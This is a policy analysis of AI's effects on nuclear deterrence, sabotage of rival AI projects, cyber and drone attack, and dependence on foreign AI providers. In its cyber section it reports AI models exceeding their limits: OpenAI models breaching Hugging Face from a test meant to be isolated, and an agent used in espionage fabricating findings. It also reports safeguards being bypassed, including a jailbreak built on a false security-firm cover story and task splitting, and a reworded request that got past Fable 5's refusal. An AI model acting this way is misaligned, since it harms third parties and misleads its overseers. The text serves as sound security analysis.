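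Still, if a sensor had a 90 per cent chance of working, a leader who relied on it to strike first would run a one in ten risk of facing all 40 launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody can rehearse a splendid first strike against the real target, so the 90 per cent figure would be a guess.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen, and a modern submarine is quiet compared with the noise of the sea around it. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also mentions sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which could give warning when a submarine passes through. (*Artificial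 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a US Navy research effort that built ocean datasets so that AI could learn to track better than people.)

Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Covering the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. AI could also help with the deception. The Modern War Institute essay suggests drones that imitate a submarine's movements and noise.

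Pimpale is more optimistic about detection, but the methods he describes have large limitations. Radar can pick up a submarine's wake only in certain circumstances. Lasers on satellites could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither would keep a submarine in view, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The first satellite in the United States' planned radar constellation is due to launch in 2028.

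Geography makes some countries' submarines more vulnerable than others'. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines reach the open ocean directly from either coast. Russia and China can reduce the danger to their submarines by keeping them close to home, where their own ships and sensors can protect them.

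Mobile launchers, the trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, are probably more exposed. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through, and pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing could be used to train a model to recognise them. AI would help an attacker even if it only narrowed down where a launcher might be, because in most published models of such an attack, the attacker bombards that whole area, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads. But the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani described work by Thomas MacDonald on ways to hide launchers, such as hanging nets over roads and building decoy trucks. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites.

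Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived a first strike. The United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. According to Winter-Levy, it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so 20 could get through even if interceptors stopped nine in ten. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data about enemy missile tests, which the enemy can disguise. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which missile interceptors could not stop.

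An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think hacking is the most plausible way AI could weaken nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. But the order may not have to come from the capital. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told them to retaliate if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to commanders in the field if its leaders stopped responding.

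On balance, these studies suggest that AI will make nuclear forces easier to find well before it makes them easy to eliminate. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether the ability to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal, but not all of it, matters. Most academic theorists think it hardly does, because if an attack destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal, the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. American policy has long assumed that it does matter, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A government that thinks this way could become bolder as its AI improved, even with no prospect of destroying every weapon.

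A defender can respond to a new threat only if it notices in time. New satellites and undersea sensor fields take years to build, and other countries can watch this happen. But if an intelligence agency made a breakthrough in analysing data it already had, a rival might not learn that its launchers could now be located. Winter-Levy thinks such temporary periods of vulnerability are possible, and that very fast progress in AI would make them more dangerous.

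A state that feared such a window might take risks to protect itself. It could let junior commanders launch missiles or, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, rig its arsenal to fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the damage to the climate would deter an attacker whose defences could stop any missile. These measures would make a disarming attack less attractive but an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to hand dangerous parts of its nuclear system to AI. A leader in AI therefore has some reason to reassure its rivals about their arsenals, even if it could threaten those arsenals.

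### Wars that nuclear weapons do not prevent

Most political units have no nuclear weapons, and those that have them can use them to protect only what is vital. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' existence. Goldstein and Salib think a country that won the race to AGI could win wars of this kind almost at will. If China won the race, the United States could still protect its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries around that sea would then have to defend themselves or accept Chinese terms.

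The survival of other countries' arsenals may not do much to reassure a state without nuclear weapons. Its safety would depend on whether a nuclear ally would risk its own cities to defend it, and Gallois thought no government would do that.

A state that can win a war may also be unable to rule the country afterwards. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite having far better technology than its enemies. These wars are a good reason to doubt that AI would let one state impose its will on the whole world. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the American public grew tired of sending soldiers to both, and a government that fought and policed with machines might face less pressure to leave.

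### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might act before they knew what a leader in AI could do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it expected the project to make the rival dominant. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the usual term for the nuclear standoff that Jervis described.

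Under MAIM, a state threatens its rival's AI project rather than its cities. It might begin by secretly interfering with the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of a trigger is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. They think rivals would have good reason to act then, because a recursion could give one state an unbeatable lead or produce a system that nobody could control.

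The threat might work because AI projects are easy to attack. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is weak, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but it would fall behind competitors that spent the same time and money on research.

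Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics make too much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state practising MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM therefore needs no second strike, and the saboteur can stay anonymous.

The trigger for carrying out the threat is a weak point. David Abecassis, one of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive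 it would have to be. But a recursion would be harder to notice than a power grid failure, because it would take place on a company's own computers and would probably come on gradually as AI systems took over more of the research.

A rival would therefore rely on its spies. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, they could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and set off a needless attack. A developer could also spread its training over several sites. Once a model is trained, destroying the data centre achieves little if a copy of the weights exists elsewhere with enough chips to run it. Pimpale lists sabotage among the options of a country that is falling behind, but thinks it could work only if it came early.

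RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues made a different objection: a state that gives up its project loses the project, and that is also all it loses if a rival sabotages it. Call the value of succeeding W, the loss of the project L, and the chance that sabotage works s. Stopping costs L for certain. Carrying on brings (1 − s) × W − s × L, which is better than stopping whenever s is less than 1. To change this, the saboteur has to inflict some further cost C, large enough that

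s × C > (1 − s) × (W + L).

If sabotage works half the time, C has to be larger than W and L combined. When the prize is as large as world domination, the punishment would have to be terrible, and another nuclear power might not believe the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also written for RAND, Mazarr looks to mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

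Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that the rival, instead of stopping or racing, can go on developing AI while keeping people in charge of the research. If this keeps it safe from sabotage, it gives up much less than L. They add that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. This makes MAIM more plausible as a way to discourage one dangerous method than as a way to prevent superintelligence altogether, but it then works only if outsiders can tell which method a rival is using.

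Critics also fear escalation, since a state acting on poor intelligence could bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections and a known ladder of responses would reduce it. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Their reply works if governments would resort to sabotage anyway, but a doctrine meant to regulate sabotage could, by treating it as normal, lead to attacks by governments that would otherwise have held back.

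A government sure that it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack has less reason to risk bombing a rival's data centre, so secure arsenals could make MAIM less necessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also borrows from the Cold War, proposing to make the United States resilient enough that a rival's head start would not be decisive. This would reduce the pressure on both sides to strike early, but only if a country could withstand whatever the leading country's AI made possible.

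### Whether the advantage would come slowly

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says the first premise of MAIM is that superintelligence leads to world domination. Some researchers doubt that any technology with so many uses could give one state such an advantage so suddenly.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gain most from such technologies are those that spread them through the whole economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook both Germany and Britain, in Ding's account, because it used new machine tools in many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if a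 model improves quickly, firms still have to build products on it, reorganise their work and find out where it fails. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, partly because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors.

If this is right, a lead of a few months in frontier models matters little, and a country that starts behind may still come out ahead by using AI better. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes the competition as partly a marathon, won by whoever gains the most from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that was behind at first could overtake the leader if it handled AI's failures better.

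The evidence from 2026 supports part of this argument. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling every few months, far faster than any economy can reorganise. But this is compatible with the argument of Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor, which is about the gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it. Naam and METR also reported that AI did worse in messy, open-ended work than on easily checked tasks, as the three would expect.

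AI companies may be an exception because they can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it, without waiting for customers or regulators. The recent speed-up that METR measured in Anthropic's models may mean AI was already accelerating AI research, though more chips or better methods could also explain it. If the speed-up continued, the leading company's models could pull far ahead while workers in most offices and factories were still learning to use older ones.

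AI might also change military power before it spreads through the rest of the economy. The United States built the first atomic bombs in a few years through a special programme, without first reorganising its whole economy. An intelligence agency that used AI to search its existing satellite images for missile launchers would need only its own data, chips and staff. Breaking into an enemy's networks would require similarly little from the wider economy. In both cases, slow diffusion would give a rival little protection beyond the time commanders would take to trust the results and change their plans.

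This objection is much stronger against Pimpale's forecast, because producing cheap interceptors and thousands of satellites would require AI to transform an entire industry. Until then, a leader in AI might know where many of its rival's weapons were but lack the means to destroy them all at once.

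## How AI lowers the cost of cyber and drone attack, and what it gives defenders

Breaking into a well-protected computer network takes skilled people, and most governments have too few of them. AI models can now do much of this work, so anyone with access to a good model can attempt far more intrusions for the same money. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Drones have made some physical attacks much cheaper, though AI accounts for only part of that change.

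### What AI agents do in an intrusion

An intruder has to map the target's network, find a flaw that lets them in, collect passwords, move to more important machines and copy any valuable data. Until 2025, attackers mostly used language models as assistants, for example to write deceptive emails (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a language model carried out most of the intrusion itself.

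Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, mainly to approve break-ins and the use of stolen passwords, and to decide which data to take.

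In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model ran for one to four hours and the human operator worked for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 intrusions at once. In practice the number would be lower, because operators had to check the model's findings, which were often overstated and sometimes fabricated. They included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

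This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. The company could see what they asked Claude to do but not the rest of their operation, and it sells AI for cyber defence, so it had some reason to stress how much had changed. The 80 to 90 per cent is a share of the work, and the rest included the most important decisions. Still, the group mostly used free, widely available tools. Its advantage came from running many of them at once with few people, and other groups can copy that.

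In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models found a new flaw and used it on the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, reaching its production systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test that OpenAI believed it had isolated. Much of the press wrote that they had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models followed their instructions to find paths through a computer system, and that people had failed to enforce any limits.

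The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department by December. The British attack disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a well-written email to an intrusion run entirely by a model, so these cases are weaker evidence about autonomous attack than the espionage campaign is.

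### Tests on simulated networks

Because attackers seldom publish their success rates, British agencies test AI models on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measure how far each model gets. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported on one such test in March 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the best public models of eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress, while the best model of early 2026 got more than halfway, though no model finished. A full attempt cost about £65. Models did much worse at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and when they had to manage several processes at once.

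The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, has a cyber range called The Last Ones that simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

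In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven attempts in ten. The gap was wider when the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them.

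The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could do with them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects, because its builders planted a route through it. In December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no planted route. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra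 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

The newer model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models got through by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

This result is limited evidence of how AI would perform against real organisations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was small, had automated protection but no security staff, and used none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep closed to them. Peter Haigh of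 the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### What £1 million buys

At £65 an attempt, £1 million buys about 15,000 attempts. If each attempt replaced the 20 hours an expert would need for The Last Ones, the money would buy about 300,000 hours of work, or about 170 experts for a year. Any government and many criminal groups could afford £1 million.

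This calculation overstates the threat because an attacker wants successes. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs on average

c ÷ p.

If each attempt costs £65 (c), a success rate (p) of three in ten gives a cost of about £217 per success. At a rate of one in 1,000, each success costs £65,000, and the whole £1 million buys about 15. In the test that produced the £65 figure, no model completed the attack, so p for a full takeover was close to zero. The £65 also excludes the wages of people who check the results and the cost of first getting into the network, since ranges usually start the attacker inside.

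Fifteen thousand attempts on one network are not independent, because a model that lacks a skill the attack requires will probably fail for the same reason each time. Repetition also gives the defender more opportunities to notice the attack. If a security team spots one attempt in five, the chance that ten attempts all go unnoticed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The NCSC found that the models of early 2026 were noisy and fairly easy to detect. That could change, because tests on cyber ranges have not penalised models for setting off alarms, and so have not measured how quietly a model could operate if its user wanted it to.

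The threat is more worrying if the attacker spreads the attempts over 15,000 organisations. If one in a hundred has an old, unrepaired flaw that the model can exploit, about 150 are vulnerable. Hospitals, local councils and a defence ministry's suppliers may be among them even if the ministry itself is safe.

*AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) concluded in April that a human expert would still do the 32-step job more cheaply, faster and more reliably than Mythos Preview. That was a reasonable objection to a model that failed seven times in ten. It is much weaker against one that succeeded 12 times out of 12 at a median cost of $168, which buys very little of an expert's time. At $1.30 to the pound, £1 million would pay for about 7,700 such runs. Most would succeed against unmonitored networks like Zero Energy, but nobody has published a comparable figure for networks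 with a good security team.

### What defenders gain, and how fast they have to be

A defender can search its own systems openly, with the source code and the help of the people who built them. When AISI tried this, a frontier model found a five-step attack on the institute's cloud systems. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost under £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

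Other defenders have had similar results. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite, and the developers repaired it before anyone could exploit it. In a two-year contest that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until August 2025, AI systems found and repaired flaws in real open-source software without human help. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official said the British government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover.

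Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it in time. If a defender finds it L days before an attacker does, and takes r days to install a repair everywhere, the attacker never gets to use it so long as

r < L.

Early access to the best models makes L larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A defender with the best closed model therefore has a few months before anyone can download a comparable one and remove its safeguards. Attackers who can trick a closed model, as the espionage group did, don't have to wait that long.

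Most of the difficulty is in fixing flaws quickly. Haigh advises organisations to deal with them within hours, not days. Many cannot, because a hospital or power company has to check that a fix will not stop its equipment from working, and some old systems no longer get fixes. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, which can leave organisations that are slow to install it worse off than before. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

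This work still needs skilled staff to judge which reported flaws are real, which repairs are urgent, and whether to disconnect a system that people are using. Models are not yet ready to do this alone. In a test by Simbian, a security vendor, frontier models fell well short of defending systems without human help, SecurityBrief US reported. A vendor's own benchmark is weak evidence, but AISI's project also relied on engineers who understood the system.

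The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that there is no single balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, because the balance depends on what each side pays to build and manage skilled organisations. She was disputing the common view that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard them all. Woodward and Rogoyski apply her argument to AI and conclude that well-resourced defenders may gain while others fall further behind. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than a general claim that AI favours one side.

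In the long run, defenders might do even better, because when one company fixes a flaw in widely used software, the flaw is gone for everyone who installs the update. But programmers keep adding new code, and AI now lets people with little expertise write a lot of it.

### The position of a small state

A small state uses much the same operating systems, databases and browsers as a large one, so it benefits when Google or a foreign government finds a flaw in them. But it has to find the flaws in its own tax system or land registry itself, and it may have only a few people who can. An attack on government systems can harm the whole country. In 2022, before AI agents could do much of the work in such an attack, criminals locked up the Costa Rican government's computers for ransom, and the country declared a national emergency.

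The usual advice is to get basic security right. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* still recommends effective security controls as the best defence, and suggests using AI to check code for vulnerabilities before deploying it. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise wrote that AI did not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. The later Zero Energy result makes that less certain. Even so, attackers will probably try easier targets first, and a government can remove many weaknesses without owning a frontier model.

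A government will still want access to the best models. If it gets them months after its enemies do, it loses most of L, and a foreign supplier could cut off its access altogether. Open-weight models offer a fallback, though they were weaker on the 2026 tests.

A small state could also attack more cheaply. That may help it spy on a larger neighbour, but it does much less to deter an invasion. Gallois's argument for small nuclear forces depended on their ability to destroy cities, and no cyberattack so far has come close to that. Governments can usually restore a network after an attack, and an attacker cannot be sure that the same method will work again.

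### Drones and control of territory

A cyberattack can disrupt a government without an attacker entering its territory. The political theorist Stephen Sims thinks cheap drones with AI are making physical attacks more like this. In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, published in The New Atlantis, he argues that a state could once assume that bases and power stations far behind its borders were fairly safe. Now an unsuspecting lorry driver can deliver a container of drones to within range of them.

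His main examples are two operations from June 2025. In the first, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at airfields as far away as Siberia, using drones that had been hidden in lorries and driven there. The drones flew part of the way by themselves before human pilots took over, and Ukraine had trained software on photographs of an old bomber in a museum to recognise the aircraft and their weak points. Less than two weeks later, Israel launched small drones from inside Iran against radar and missile sites, using AI to help choose the targets, and then sent its air force.

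Sims expects rebels, terrorists and other small groups to acquire the same means. Weak states could then lose control of much of their territory to warlords, or to companies that govern on behalf of a great power, as the Hudson's Bay Company once did for Britain in North America. Strong states would survive by watching their populations far more closely. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that it might not happen at all.

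Both of Sims's examples, however, were state operations that depended on intelligence services able to identify targets and smuggle equipment across a hostile country. Israel's drones opened the way for an expensive air force, and Sims concedes that Ukraine's raid did not change the fighting at the front. A group that bought the same drones would still lack the more expensive capabilities these governments used.

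In a long war, the number of drones matters as much as their quality, because most are lost within a few flights. The Ukrainian government said the country made more than two million in 2024. Both Ukraine and Russia have needed factories, trained pilots, engineers who can adapt to the enemy's jamming, and a steady supply of motors, batteries and electronics. States can usually organise and pay for this more easily than rebels can. But many of the parts have come from China, so a state that makes its own drones may still depend on a foreign supplier.

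Smaller forces have had successes with drones, but they have found it hard to keep a lead. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but still lost the city. Rebels in Myanmar used drones to help capture army posts in 2023. The army then bought many drones and jammers of its own and won back some of the ground. The Houthis in Yemen are better evidence for Sims. They have disrupted shipping in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and American airstrikes have not defeated them. But the Houthis also govern millions of people and get weapons and parts from Iran, so they resemble a small state with a foreign supplier more than a handful of people with a container.

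Drones can help break a government's monopoly of force without transferring it to anyone else. Someone who can burn down a substation from 50 kilometres away still cannot collect taxes or settle disputes in the town the substation served. Sims therefore makes a stronger case that weak states will lose control than that small groups will replace them. AI could strengthen the argument if it let a few people do the planning and target-finding that now takes an intelligence service.

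### When a state cannot stop attacks from its own soil

A government that loses control of an armed group may also lose some of its legal protection from other states. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force on one another's territory, with exceptions for consent, authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments claim that if an armed group attacks them from a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it, self-defence allows them to strike the group there without that country's permission. The validity of this "unwilling or unable" doctrine is contested. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Turkey relied on the idea in Iraq in 1996, and the United States did so when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

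Terranova expects AI to make more states "unable". Under the doctrine, one sign of inability is a lack of resources to deal with the group. If AI gives small groups better weapons faster than it gives poor governments better defences, more governments will fail this test through no fault of their own. She thinks the least developed countries are the most exposed.

The doctrine would apply only after an armed attack, which most states take to include bombardment and cyber operations that kill or seriously injure people or cause significant damage to property. A drone strike on a power station could qualify, but stealing files, as in the 2025 campaign, normally would not.

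An attacker can run AI agents on rented or hijacked computers in a country it has no other connection to. That country's government may not know about the attack until another state accuses it of failing to prevent it.

Terranova would drop "unable" from the doctrine, so that a state could use force without consent only where the host government was unwilling to act. That would protect weak but cooperative governments. But if the host was powerless and refused consent, the victim of a real attack would have no lawful way to stop it. A strong state in that position would be tempted to call the host unwilling and strike anyway. Krasner observes that leaders have treated the rule against intervention as provisional, which suggests that many would do so.

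A weak state can take some steps to protect itself under the current doctrine. Lawyers consider, among other factors, whether the host government makes such attacks a crime, investigates them and arrests those responsible. A government that does this openly, and asks for foreign help when its own police cannot cope, is harder to describe as unwilling, and its request gives other states an alternative to bombing. But that help may consist of software, intelligence and technicians that the helper can later withdraw.

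## Dependence on AI that a foreign government or a company can withdraw

Software that runs on a foreign company's computers can stop working overnight. On 12 June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for two purposes, and the government had tried to drive the company out of defence work.

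### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Stopping the trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria and hardly affected Germany, so Berlin could expect favours without making an open threat. Hirschman thought this power depended on how much the weaker country gained from the trade, and on how long and painful it would be to find other partners. Businesses in the weaker country that depended on the trade would also press their government to keep the stronger country happy.

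Hirschman was mostly concerned with pairs of countries. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar reasoning to networks, under the name "weaponized interdependence". Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join the system that most others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. One of their main examples was SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of American pressure and a European regulation.

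A company that runs a frontier model receives every question that a foreign ministry puts to the model, and it can refuse to answer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. American courts or agencies may be able to demand data that an American company holds. A provider can also make a service worse without stopping it. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and sends the request to an older model. Another provider could send requests to an older model without telling the user.

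Farrell and Newman added that a state needs legal authority over the hub, as well as laws and agencies suited to using it. The US government clearly has authority over companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but in June 2026 it was much less clear that the government had a suitable law.

### What a cut-off costs each side

Hirschman's reasoning suggests a rough measure. Let c be what the customer loses on each day of a cut-off, and t the number of days it takes to replace the supplier. The cut-off then costs the customer about

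c × t.

Call the supplier's own loss s. The supplier has most power over the customer when c × t is large and s is small.

In a hypothetical example, a country uses a foreign AI model in its tax office, hospitals and cyber defence, and would lose €5 million a day without it. Moving everything to another model would take 60 days, so a cut-off would cost the country €300 million, while the supplier would lose €30 million in sales. If the supplier's government threatens a cut-off to win a trade concession that would cost the country €100 million, the country does better by giving in.

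Now suppose the country keeps a weaker model ready on its own computers. It can switch to that model in five days, and then loses only €1 million a day until it has a full replacement. The cut-off costs 5 × 5 + 55 × 1 = €80 million, which is less than the cost of the concession, so the country can refuse even though its own model is weaker than the foreign one.

A cut-off could also drive away the supplier's other customers. If they took €400 million of business elsewhere, the supplier would lose more than the target would, so the target might doubt that the supplier would carry out the threat.

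Real losses vary more than this. A day without cyber defence may cause no losses in a quiet week but large ones during an attack, so a government should estimate its losses for the worst day as well as for an average one. In a war, some of the losses are lives and territory, which are hard to value in euros.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

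The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The European Union had been negotiating for weeks to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed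 signals* (2026). Some companies may not have known at first that they were affected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for sales tools and other software that sent requests to the models automatically.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce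 Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because the law did not require them to.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. According to an article from CEPA, a think tank, the researchers asked models to review the security of code with known and deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, so the researchers asked it to fix the code, and it did. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders do this kind of work every day.

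Anthropic's later tests supported its account. The company found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working attack that Fable had produced. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the results, but the government has not published an assessment that contradicts them.

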